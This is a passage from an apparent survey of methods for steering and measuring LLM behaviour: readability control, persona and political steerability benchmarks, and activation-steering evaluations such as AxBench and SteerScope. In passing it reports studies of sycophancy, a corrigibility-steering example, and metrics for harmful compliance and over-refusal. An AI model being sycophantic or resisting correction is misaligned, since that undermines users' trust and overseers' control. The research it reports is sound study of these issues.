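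Recent evidence covers reading difficulty alone. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) asked three newer commercial models for passages at five levels. They defined each level as a range of grade levels, such as 8 to 10, on the average of four readability formulas. From a single prompt, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash wrote in the requested range 31.6% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 21.1% of the time. A model that ignored the request and always wrote in the same range would be right about 20% of the time.

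They then used a program to direct the revisions. It measured each draft, prompted the model to replace words, restructure sentences or both, and kept an edit only if the text moved closer to the band without losing too many of the original names, numbers and keywords. GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2 reached the band in 92.5–98.8% of runs, after an average of two rounds of edits or fewer. These results are not exactly comparable with those from single prompts, because the revisions started from existing passages, some of which may already have been close to the target. Still, revising with measured feedback took far fewer attempts than the 128 given to the small Llama without feedback, probably because the program specified what kind of edit to make and discarded edits that made the draft worse.

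Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues point out that their program uses the same formulas to guide its changes and to judge success, so the result shows control over a readability score, not over how hard people find the text. The content check also detects missing facts but not altered ones. They didn't measure formality, so the passages that reached the right grade may also have become more or less formal.

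## Measuring how far prompts shift a model's opinions and persona

To measure control over a model's opinions or personality, researchers ask it many questions, with and without a prompt that describes a persona, and compare the two patterns of answers. They need many questions because one answer about taxes is weak evidence that a model leans left, whereas a tester can score formality from a single email.

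### An index of steerability

*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) measures how far prompts shift a model on 32 traits and beliefs, such as agreeableness, risk-seeking and the view that the ends justify the means. It uses a public set of first-person statements from Anthropic, which are positive if they express a trait and negative if they express its opposite. For agreeableness, "It is important to be kind" is positive and "I am cold and aloof" is negative.

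The control input is a system message that lists k statements, all expressing the same side of a trait, as principles the model abides by. The model is then shown other statements about the same trait and asked whether it would say each one, yes or no. Half of these test statements express the opposite of the trait, so a model that always says yes scores near the middle of the scale. The program records whichever of "yes" and "no" the model rates as more probable for the next word, without having it write a reply.

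From the answers, Miehling and colleagues estimate a profile, which is a probability distribution for how often the model answers in line with the trait, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). Let p be the baseline profile and pₖ the profile after k statements. P⁺ and P⁻ are the profiles of a model that gave every answer for the trait or every answer against it. The steerability index in the positive direction is

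γ⁺ₖ = [W(p, P⁺) − W(pₖ, P⁺)] / W(P⁺, P⁻)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. The index is therefore the distance the model has moved towards the positive extreme, as a share of the distance between the two extremes. For the negative direction, P⁻ replaces P⁺ in the numerator. If a prompt backfires, the index is negative.

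Suppose the extremes lie at 0 and 1 and a model's baseline agreeableness averages 0.8. One agreeable principle raises the average to 0.9, so the index is (0.2 − 0.1)/1 = 0.1. One disagreeable principle lowers it to 0.4, so the index in that direction is (0.8 − 0.4)/1 = 0.4. Both shifts cover half the available distance, but the second index is four times as large. With three principles, the averages might reach 0.95 and 0.2, giving indices of 0.15 and 0.6. The agreeable index cannot exceed 0.2, however many principles are added.

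This ceiling makes the results harder to interpret. Miehling and colleagues tested six small open models, now several generations old, and found that they were usually harder to move towards a trait than away from it. A single statement moved Meta's Llama 3 8B by an average of 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away. But its baseline averaged 0.75 across the 32 scales, leaving three times as much room below as above, which may explain most of the difference. IBM's Granite 7B is a clearer case of resistance. About a third of the scale lay above its baseline, yet one statement moved it by only 0.05 towards a trait and 0.16 away.

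Adding statements usually moved the models further. More capable models moved more and levelled off sooner, perhaps because they could infer the persona from one or two statements. Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium sometimes moved less after more statements. Miehling and colleagues suggest this could be a by-product of defences against attacks that fill a prompt with examples of bad behaviour, but they didn't test this.

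### Answering as a member of a Reddit community

*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can answer questions on many subjects as members of particular Reddit communities would. It uses 30 contrasting pairs of communities, such as r/Parenting and r/childfree. For each topic that both communities in a pair discussed, GPT-4o received 50 comments from each, with the communities' names hidden. GPT-4o then wrote four-option questions and picked the answer that each community would give. The benchmark has about 5,500 items because it counts each of its roughly 2,750 questions once for each community.

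Thirteen models answered the questions with no context, with the community's name, with 12 sample answers on the same topic, or with both. The table shows the percentage of five models' answers that matched GPT-4o's.

| Model | No context | Name | Sample answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.9 | 60.7 | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.5 | 60.9 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.3 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 59.8 |
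| Mistral 7B | 48.0 | 51.1 | 64.2 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.1 | 33.0 | 34.0 | 36.6 |

The highest score was 64.6%, but steering contributed less than ten points of it. The smallest Llama did worse with steering than without. The first column also shows that some questions can't detect steering, because the two communities share the same reference answer. Without context, a model can't tell which community it is answering for, so it could average no more than about 50% if the two answers always differed. Three of these models scored higher. A stricter test would use only questions with two different answers and require the model to get both right.

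Chen and colleagues report human accuracy of 81%, about 16 points above the best model. That comparison is unreliable because the people chose between two options, while the models had four. The 81% also appears to come from a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, which corrects for chance agreement. If the two options were equally common, that kappa would mean about 91% raw agreement.

This agreement comes from four volunteers who knew Reddit. It supports a modest use of the machine-made answers, since it suggests GPT-4o can usually identify a contrast that people familiar with the communities recognize. But GPT-4o didn't survey the members, and one "correct" option can't show how divided a community is. The answers may also favour models that resemble GPT-4o, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4o wrote the sample answers too, so the score when a model is given only the community's name is better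 evidence of what it already knows. Scores on single subjects should be read with particular care because they can depend on few items. Qwen2.5 32B beat Llama 3.2 3B by 53 points on abortion, but that subject has only 32 items.

### Seven commercial models on a political questionnaire

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models in May 2026. They wrote 12 personas, covering four positions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian) at three levels of intensity. Each persona was a paragraph in the system message, phrased as "You believe...". Seven models then rated 70 political statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each model rated every statement ten times under each persona and ten times at baseline, for a total of 63,700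 answers.

The researchers converted the answers into positions from 0 to 100 on four axes. Their main measure uses two of these, economic (left to market) and society (progress to tradition), and averages the straight-line distance from the baseline over the 12 personas:

D = (1/12) Σ ‖μ_persona − μ_baseline‖

where each μ is the model's average position. In a second experiment, four personas each combined an economic position with a social one, such as left-wing and traditional. Joining a model's four resulting positions gives a quadrilateral, and its area as a share of the whole square is the coverage.

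| Model | Average distance moved | Coverage, % |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 33.3 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 33.3 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 31.4 | 23.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.2 | 11.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.8 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 26.5 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3.1 | 24.0 | 10.6 |

The margins of error on the distances overlap too much to rank neighbouring models, but coverage separates them better. Claude and Grok moved about equally far on average, but Grok covered nearly three times as much of the square. The persona explained 88% of the variation in economic positions and 93% on the society axis, while differences between models explained under 3%. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the persona figures are high partly because they chose personas from across the political range. Prompt length had little effect. A neutral persona as long as the most extreme ones moved DeepSeek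 by 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 for the extreme ones.

Stronger wording didn't always shift a model's answers further. On the economic axis, five of the seven models ended up less far left with the radical left persona than with the version one step milder. Hedging doesn't explain this, since they chose the neutral option only 1.9% of the time under the radical persona, compared with 37.9% at baseline. The cause could be safety training, the persona's wording or the questionnaire, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

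Starting positions matter here, as they do for Miehling's index. The most extreme right-wing persona moved models 52.0 points on average and the most extreme left-wing one 37.8, but six of the seven models started on the left and so had less room to move that way. The left-wing persona also brought models closer to its target, to within 7.9 points compared with 11.5 for the right-wing one. Bućan and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the models' starting positions, not to a greater tendency to comply with one side. Their figures for the government axis, which runs from authority to liberty, only partly support this. From a baseline of about 56, the authoritarian persona moved models 49.9 points, or 89% of the available distance, while the libertarian one moved them 29.3 points, or 67%.

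Models also had trouble separating positions that usually go together. All seven came closer to the left-progressive and right-traditional corners than to the left-traditional and right-progressive ones. When personas specified only economics and government, the models' positions on the society axis still varied by 32 to 62 points, much as asking for formality also changes reading difficulty. The questionnaire may cause some of this, because a single statement can count towards several axes. It is unlikely to be the only cause, since *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) reports the same difficulty in open-ended text. GPT-4 judged which stance each generated statement supported, and the models matched the requested stance less often for personas with unusual combinations of traits.

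Bućan and colleagues warn that forced answers may exaggerate steerability. A model that would have hedged or argued both sides has to choose a label, and its choice then counts as movement. At baseline, the share of neutral answers ranged from 6.4% for Gemini to 81.6% for Qwen, so some of Qwen's large movement may be a change from neutrality to any opinion. When the researchers allowed DeepSeek to refuse, it did so in only 5 of 420 cases, but they didn't try this with the other models.

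### Does a different score mean different behaviour?

In a small check, Miehling and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B an open question about whether it often starts arguments. Without steering, it answered that it was an AI assistant and didn't argue with people. When steered with one disagreeable principle, it answered "Yeah! I love to stir the pot". The persona clearly affected its writing, but the check didn't test whether the model would actually start an argument.

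*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) compared 11 models' self-reports with their behaviour in four tasks. One task measured sycophancy, here the tendency to give in to other people's opinions. On this task, models' stated intentions correlated with their behaviour at 0.47 when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, but at −0.07 when they were in separate conversations. The questionnaire had apparently influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. For honesty, measured by how models adjusted their stated confidence, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53.

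Kocielnik and colleagues then gave the models 30 different personas. Self-reports became more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but they still didn't predict behaviour across conversations for any of the nine models where they had failed to before. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) describes a similar result, in which questionnaire answers revealed whether a model had an agreeable persona but its sycophancy in a task did not.

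These findings concern personality, and opinions may carry over better from questionnaires to behaviour. To behave consistently, a model that agrees with a tax cut on a questionnaire only has to write in favour of it, but a model that calls itself cautious has to make cautious choices. To test this, researchers would need to give the political personas to the same models and score their essays and conversations, as Xu and colleagues scored written answers from models given personality targets. Bućan and colleagues leave open-ended answers to future work.

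Unlike a persona in the system message, a user's politics usually aren't given as an explicit instruction. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) simulated users who revealed their views over several messages about abortion. All six systems took a position at some point, but Grok argued against strongly liberal users, which a test with instructed personas would not predict.

### When resistance is wanted

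Miehling and colleagues regard resistance as a shortcoming because they want models that can represent many value systems, and a model that stays close to its default can't. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) traces the problem to the training that makes models helpful and harmless. The paper argues that this training is crucial for safety but also produces a generic, accommodating assistant persona that often overrides the one a user requests. For example, a model may write a polite character when a novelist asks for a cruel one.

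The opposing view is that training is supposed to make some changes difficult. Miehling's scales include psychopathy and a willingness to use physical force for good ends. A developer who has trained a model to score low on psychopathy would see a large upward shift as a failure, yet the average index counts it as steerability. Bućan and colleagues add that a highly steerable model may simply be sycophantic, and that whoever writes the system message can give it political views without the user knowing. For a school tutor, the provider might write that message, and parents and teachers would have no say in it.

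They still consider a limit on how far prompts can shift a model to be more serious than a biased default. Anyone who controls the system message can change a default, but removing a limit takes retraining or changes to the model's internals. That is why a developer who doesn't trust everyone who writes system messages would build in such a limit.

The disagreement is therefore about which changes a model should allow, and for whom. The measures can't settle this because they record only how far the answers moved. A small shift also doesn't prove that a model resisted the prompt. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models given a centrist persona stayed close to their default answers, even though those answers scored as left-libertarian. The models may have already treated their defaults as centrist.

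A tester could decide in advance which shifts a model should permit and which it should resist, and report the two groups separately. Well-targeted training would produce large permitted shifts and small shifts of the other kind. The existing results don't show that pattern. Granite 7B barely moved towards ordinary personality traits, where there was little reason to resist. The most extreme authoritarian persona moved the seven commercial models to an average of about 6 out of 100 on the liberty scale. Choosing authoritarian answers on a questionnaire harms nobody, though. The same models might have refused to write propaganda for that persona, but Bućan and colleagues didn't ask them to.

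## Scoring interventions on a model's internal activations

A model may not act on the option it picks in a questionnaire, and tests of activation steering have the same problem. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility, here a willingness to let people change it. The system message told the model never to allow such changes. When they asked whether it authorized a switch to a more formal tone and gave it the choices yes and no, the steered model chose yes. When they asked again without the choices, it replied that it couldn't change its tone "without proper authorization".

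This example has one reply in each format, so it doesn't show how often the two formats give different results. But researchers had often judged steering methods with multiple-choice questions, and this case gave a reason to doubt those results.

### Making a steering vector and adding it

Pres and colleagues were testing contrastive activation addition, which makes its vector by subtracting one average from another, as in the earlier example of formal and informal texts. The researcher records the activations at one chosen layer, which is one of the model's successive processing steps. There they form a list of thousands of numbers for each token, and the subtraction is

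v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average for texts that show the wanted behaviour, μ₋ is the average for texts that show the opposite, and v is the steering vector. While the model writes, a program adds the vector to the activations at that layer, usually at every token:

h′ = h + αv

where h is the original activation, h′ is the steered one and α is the steering strength.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. If formal texts average (3, 1) and informal ones (1, 1), the steering vector is the difference, (2, 0). If the model's activation partway through a reply is (0.5, 4), steering at strength 1 changes it to (2.5, 4), and the model continues from there. Steering at strength 3 changes it to (6.5, 4), which may be far from anything the model produces on ordinary text, and the writing may become incoherent. A negative strength pushes towards informality.

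The subtraction also captures every other difference between the two sets. If most of the formal examples are about law, the vector will push the model towards legal subjects too. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) created this fault deliberately for ten concepts by drawing about 90% of the examples from one group of topics. On a scale from 0 to 2, the score of a vector built from averages fell from 0.57 to 0.31. Removing the part of the vector that pointed towards the topic raised the score to 0.58.

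Sparse autoencoders supply steering vectors without contrasting examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns to rebuild each of the model's activations by combining a few directions, called features, from a set of many thousands. A language model usually labels each feature based on texts that activate it, and a researcher can then steer with a feature whose label fits the goal.

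Researchers can also train a vector directly by adjusting its numbers until the steered model gives high probability to answers that express the concept. One such method, ReFT-r1, trains the vector on answers the model wrote when prompted to express the concept. Another, RePS, uses pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without.

### Four requirements for a sound test

Pres and colleagues argue that a test of steering should use open-ended text, because that is what people want to steer. They say it should also allow comparisons between different behaviours, and between the steered model and an unsteered baseline. The test should also measure the probability the model assigns to its words, because a single reply may not show a large shift in those probabilities.

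They showed this by steering the same model towards short-sighted choices and asking it to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. Steering made short-sighted words more probable, even though the model's answer began "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the latter". After "the", "immediate" was as probable as "latter", at 39%, and "shorter" and "short" added another 16%. Without steering, none of the ten most probable words was short-sighted.

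To apply the requirements, they took 50 open-ended questions for each behaviour and had GPT-4 write two answers to each, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. They measured how steering changed each answer's log-probability, adjusting the scale so that behaviours could be compared. They focused mainly on the answers where the unsteered model had the least tendency towards the behaviour, since the others left little to correct.

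Good steering should make the wanted answers more probable and the unwanted ones less probable. On the hardest quarter of the answers, a method for truthfulness called inference-time intervention did both, by 0.08 each. Contrastive activation addition looked weaker. Its corrigibility vector lowered the probability of the unwanted answers by 0.04, but also lowered that of the wanted ones by 0.01. Its vector for short-sightedness lowered the unwanted answers by 0.05 and the wanted ones by 0.02. Both vectors still shifted the balance toward the wanted answers, though by less than the multiple-choice results had suggested.

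This test doesn't fully meet its own first requirement. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and Llama might never have produced anything like them, as Pres and colleagues acknowledge. They also used a single steering strength for contrastive activation addition, and another might have worked better.

### Three ratings in one score

*AxBench* (2025) compares activation steering with prompting and fine-tuning by having models write their own answers. It tests two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, on 500 concepts taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. The models must incorporate a given concept into their responses to everyday requests from AlpacaEval, which are usually unrelated to the concept.

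An LLM judge gives each response three ratings from 0 to 2: for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. A concept rating of 0 means that the concept is absent, 1 that it is minimal or awkward, and 2 that it fits in naturally. The harmonic mean combines the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

In an example from *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), Gemma-2-9B was steered towards the concept of alcohol and asked to translate "good evening" into French. It translated the phrase correctly, then added a reminder to drink responsibly. The judge gave the response 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 2 for following the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these, 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, which is a little below the ordinary average of 1.67.

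When the model was steered towards China and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended the Forbidden City. The answer scored 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction. The ordinary average of these scores is 1, but the harmonic mean is 0 because any zero makes the whole score zero.

This rule prevents a method from scoring well just by forcing the concept in. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes a method that averaged 0.78 for concept alone but only 0.20 on the combined score, even though the strength was chosen separately to maximize each score. The rule also gives 0 to both a normal reply that ignores the concept and gibberish that is full of it, so the score doesn't distinguish these opposite failures. One harsh rating is enough to reduce a response's score to 0, as when the judge gave 0 for ornithology to a biography that described Walt Disney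 as a bird.

### Prompting comes first

The table gives each method's average score on AxBench. The figure for full fine-tuning covers only the smaller model.

| Method | What it changes | Score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | the text the model reads | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | activations, through trained edits | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | all the model's stored numbers | 0.676 |
| LoRA | stored numbers, through a small trained addition | 0.615 |
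| ReFT-r1 | activations, through a trained vector | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | activations, through a vector made from averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | activations, through a labelled feature | 0.165 |

These averages obscure how often the methods failed completely. Because the ratings are whole numbers, a response can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. An average of 0.239 therefore means at least 76% of the responses scored zero. For sparse autoencoders, the figure is at least 83%. Even with prompting, at least 10% of the responses scored zero.

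A model can also score above zero without steering, because some requests bring up the concept anyway. Xenos and colleagues ran three unsteered models on AxBench concepts and got averages of 0.15 to 0.17, about what the sparse autoencoders scored in the original study. This suggests that 0.165 is close to what a model scores without steering, but it doesn't prove that the features had no effect, because the two studies used different judges and mostly different models.

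Prompting still scored higher than interventions on activations in the results Xenos and colleagues published in October 2026. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 1.03 and a plain difference in means scored 0.48. Their own method, which filters out topic and style, scored 0.84. Human raters ranked the methods they compared in the same order as the judge did.

One of the few steering methods that can compete with prompting works by imitating it. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token. In that study, Heyman and Vandeputte trained a model to estimate the right strength for each token. The version that intervenes at every layer beat prompting on two subsets of AxBench, although it made the smaller model's answers less relevant to the request. Xenos and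 colleagues didn't include this method in their comparison.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* points out that AxBench measures side effects only on fluency and instruction following. A high AxBench score therefore doesn't show that the rest of the model's behaviour is intact.

### A separate strength for every concept

AxBench chooses the steering strength separately for each method and concept. It tries a range of strengths on five instructions, keeps the one with the highest score, and tests it on five others. This is fairer than imposing one strength on vectors of different kinds. But the resulting score depends on a search guided by a judge, and anyone who wants to steer towards a new concept has to repeat that search. A prompt has no strength to tune, although someone has to write it. With only five instructions, the search may also settle on a poor strength by chance and make a method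 look worse than it is.

Other studies use the same kind of score but choose the strength differently. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) gives each concept its highest score across the strengths tried. Luck can inflate that score, as it could when the image study by Vafa and colleagues kept the best of five prompts. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) avoids this problem by splitting 16 text openings into five groups. It chooses the strength using four groups, scores that strength on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been used for scoring.

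Differences in steering strength may also explain some disagreements about whether steering works. According to *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), steering hardly raised the concept ratings of models trained to follow instructions, including Qwen3-8B. Xenos and colleagues tuned the strength for each concept and raised Qwen3-8B's combined score from 0.15 to 0.41 with a plain difference in means. The two studies also used different concepts and judges, so tuning is only one possible cause.

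Settings other than strength also affect a method's score, so a ranking of methods partly reflects how well each one was tuned. When Xenos and colleagues also tuned two other settings of their method for each concept, its score on Gemma-2-9B rose from 0.70 to 0.84. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a LoRA with a carefully chosen training setting scored 0.914 on Gemma-2-2B, while AxBench reports an average of 0.615 for LoRA across both models. The two figures cover different models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that AxBench underestimated fine-tuning.

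### A defence of sparse autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen argued in May 2026 that AxBench had also underestimated sparse autoencoders. On Gemma-2-9B, the features they selected scored about as high as AxBench's LoRA for several subjects, but lower than prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen changed several things at once. AxBench took its labels from Neuronpedia, a public collection where language models had described the features. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their own questions with words such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in the rest. They dropped rare tags and features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. They steered by fixing a feature at a high value instead of adding its direction. They also worked at different layers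 and used sparser autoencoders, which rebuild each activation from about ten features.

AxBench chose its strengths concept by concept, so choosing a strength for each feature can't explain the improvement. The paper reporting the improvement lists this choice as another difference and says AxBench used the same strength for all features.

Some of their checks help narrow down the cause. Less sparse autoencoders did about as well, and the filter for influence on the output made only a modest difference. Selection did help, since features chosen by their method steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested selection alone on Gemma-2-2B, leaving the steering procedure unchanged. Filtering features by what they respond to and what they make the model write raised scores by 23% over an unfiltered average of 0.140, which was still far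 below LoRA.

Easier targets probably account for some of the rest. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands simple labels better. They didn't run LoRA on these labels, so their comparison is between sparse autoencoders aimed at targets like "baseball" and LoRA aimed at AxBench's original targets. On the concept rating alone, however, the features scored close to prompting on the same labels, which is good evidence that the new labels describe what the features do.

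The study shows that a well-chosen feature can steer much better than AxBench suggested. It doesn't show that features match fine-tuning on the same task, and the approach failed on Llama 3.1 8B. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

The dispute also exposes a weakness in AxBench's targets. A feature's label describes the texts that activate it, but a feature that detects a subject won't necessarily make the model write about it. So when steering fails, the label may be wrong or the method may be weak. The AxBench researchers acknowledge that the labels are shallow. The labels also don't resemble most of what people want to control. Someone asking for holiday tips may want them shorter or more cheerful, but is unlikely to want them to mention equipment.

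### From a general aim to an exact word

Xu and colleagues designed a benchmark, SteerEval, around behaviours instead of feature labels. It covers language features, sentiment and personality, and each domain has targets at three levels, from a general aim to an exact word or mark. In sentiment, for example, the general target is enthusiasm, the middle one is celebratory emphasis, and the exact one is the word "hooray". In personality, a general target is autonomy, and the corresponding exact target is to use "self-authored".

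Each level of each domain has eight targets, and each target has 70 questions for building the vector, five for choosing the strength and 30 for testing. The researchers reworded the questions so that an ordinary answer would tend to express something other than the target. If the target is pride, the question might ask which mentors and teammates supported a project, which invites gratitude. A model then has to be steered to express pride, because the question won't prompt it.

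The judge gives the same three ratings as in AxBench, but on a scale from 0 to 4, and the score is again their harmonic mean. The table shows the scores for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three domains and a fourth, reasoning patterns, which Xu and colleagues built separately.

| Method | General aim | Way of expressing it | Exact word or mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.15 | 1.12 | 0.05 |
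| Prompt without examples | 2.99 | 3.29 | 3.14 |
| Difference in means | 2.76 | 2.55 | 0.07 |
| RePS | 2.94 | 2.52 | 1.72 |

For general aims, activation steering scored almost as high as prompting. In the three main domains alone, it scored slightly higher, with 3.00 for difference in means and 3.02 for RePS, compared with 2.96 for prompting. For exact targets, steering with difference in means fell to 0.07, almost the same as no steering. RePS fell to 1.72 and its answers became less fluent, while prompting stayed near 3.0.

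The strengths the search selected help explain the collapse. For 18 of the 24 exact targets in the main domains, it selected a strength of 1 for the difference in means, the lowest in the published results, whereas general aims mostly got strengths between 3 and 8. Apparently no strength produced the required word often enough to outweigh the harm to the rest of the answer, so the search nearly turned the steering off.

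Adding a constant vector may be a poor way to make a model produce a single word, because the model has to write the word at a particular point and then not repeat it. That would fit the finding that prompts affect some tokens strongly and others barely. But RePS also adds a constant vector and did much better, so how researchers obtain the vector must matter too.

The pattern was similar on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, where RePS did even worse on exact targets. Prompting was less reliable in some cases. On Llama, a plain instruction scored only 2.10 for exact language features, and adding three examples raised the score to 3.15.

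### Rating a word that a program could find

Xu and colleagues designed the exact targets so that a program could check them, for instance by searching for a keyword, but still had the judge rate them on the concept scale used for general aims. A 4 means that the concept is the dominant theme of the text, and a 2 means that it is only a passing detail. This scale suits an aim such as enthusiasm, but a model can completely obey an instruction to include "hooray" by using the word once, which could earn only a 2.

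A response that uses "hooray" only in passing but is otherwise perfect might be rated 2, 4 and 4, which has a harmonic mean of 3 / (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 3. If every response were like this, the average score would be 3.0, and a string search would find the word in 100% of them. The average would also be 3.0 if three-quarters of the responses got full marks and the rest left the word out, but the search would then find it in only 75%. Someone deciding whether to rely on prompting for a required word needs to know which of these is true. Xu and colleagues found that the judge agreed closely with human raters on exact targets, but that agreement doesn't distinguish the two cases, because both rated how central the word was.

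A string search alone would pass a response with "hooray" pasted onto the end. A better test would use the search to check whether the word is there and the judge to decide whether it fits. This would hardly change the result for the difference in means. Its concept ratings on exact targets were between 0.01 and 0.14 out of 4 in all four domains, so the required words must have been missing from nearly every response.

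## Weighing the intended effect against the damage

Increasing the strength of a steering vector usually produces more of the intended behaviour and more damage to everything else. AxBench's combined score reduces both to one number at one strength, so a method may rank higher only because its strength suited the scoring rule.

For a fuller comparison, the researcher runs the same test at a series of steering strengths and measures the intended effect and the loss at each one, both as changes from the unsteered model. The researcher then plots effect against loss, with one point for each strength and the unsteered model at zero on both axes. Joining the points gives the method's trade-off curve. The table shows invented figures for two methods.

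| Strength | Method A: effect | Method A: loss | Method B: effect | Method B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 6 | 0.7 | 8 |
| High | 1.0 | 20 | 1.2 | 15 |

One setting dominates another if its effect is at least as strong, its loss is no greater, and it is better on at least one of the two. At medium strength A dominates B, and at high strength B dominates A, so a tester who tried only one of these strengths would get the wrong idea of how the methods compare at the other. At low strength neither dominates, because A has both the stronger effect and the greater loss. One method dominates another if every setting of the second is dominated by at least one setting of the first. Neither A nor B dominates the other in this sense, and each would be the right choice for some users.

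### Eleven kinds of damage

*Does Steering Break Your Model?*, released in October 2026, draws such curves with a test suite called SteerScope. It compares 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B: 19 kinds of activation steering, two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning. The targets are 500 concepts of the kind AxBench uses.

SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures the intended effect, using AxBench's concept rating from 0 to 2. Eleven measure damage:

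- two judge ratings, for fluency and for relevance to the user's request
- scores on MMLU, MATH, IFEval and SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding
- accuracy on TruthfulQA, which pits true statements against common misconceptions
- two measures of social bias
- the rate of complying with harmful requests and the rate of refusing harmless ones

The last three metrics measure how well a method works in other languages, how much of its effect remains with less training data, and how much the result depends on which training examples it gets.

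The damage on each metric is

loss = (x₀ − x_α) / s

where x₀ is the unsteered model's score, x_α is the score at strength α, and s is the width of the scale, which is 2 for the judge's ratings and 1 for everything else. For metrics on which a higher number is worse, the subtraction runs the other way. If fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.5, the loss is 0.4/2 = 0.2. If MMLU accuracy falls from 70% to 66%, the loss is 0.04. The composite is the plain average of the eleven losses, so a composite of 0.10 means that the metrics got worse by a tenth of their range on average.

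### No activation method dominated prompting

For the main prompting baseline, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept. On both Gemma models, any activation method that expressed the concepts more strongly than this baseline also did more composite damage.

A-PSR, the every-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method for imitating prompts, was among the strongest methods. At the strength with the best combined score, it raised concept expression by 1.30 points on the 9B model, with a composite loss of 0.12, and by 1.20 points on the 2B model, with a loss of 0.11.

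In a separate test with English requests, the tailored prompt raised the 9B model's concept expression by 1.08 and lowered relevance by 0.04, while A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.41 and lowered relevance by 0.20. Like method A at low strength, A-PSR had the stronger effect but did more damage, so the earlier result doesn't mean that prompting dominated it.

A-PSR also needs training data, which a prompt does not. With the 144 examples per concept used in the main tests, it raised the 9B model's combined score by 1.18 on English requests, compared with 1.03 for the tailored prompt. With only 24 examples, it raised the score by 0.91, compared with 1.06 for the prompt. The two tests used different text-generation settings, but the reversal suggests that A-PSR's lead depends on having enough examples.

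At low strengths, some steering methods slightly improved other metrics instead of damaging them. To check whether any small disturbance would help, the researchers reversed the steering directions and ran MMLU again on the 2B model. Some of the gains disappeared and others turned into losses, which suggests that the gains came from a link between the particular concept and the skills MMLU tests. The gains that became losses are the better evidence, because a gain due to luck would probably also disappear on reversal.

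### The effect carries over to other languages better than the answers do

SteerScope also applied each intervention, at a fixed strength, to the same requests in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Its retention ratio compares the gains in the combined score:

retention = average gain in the other four languages / gain in English

Each gain is relative to the unsteered model in the same language, so a model being worse at Korean doesn't make the steering look worse. The table shows some of the results for the 2B model. In FLAS, a second network, trained on many concepts at once, computes the intervention from a description of the concept.

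| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

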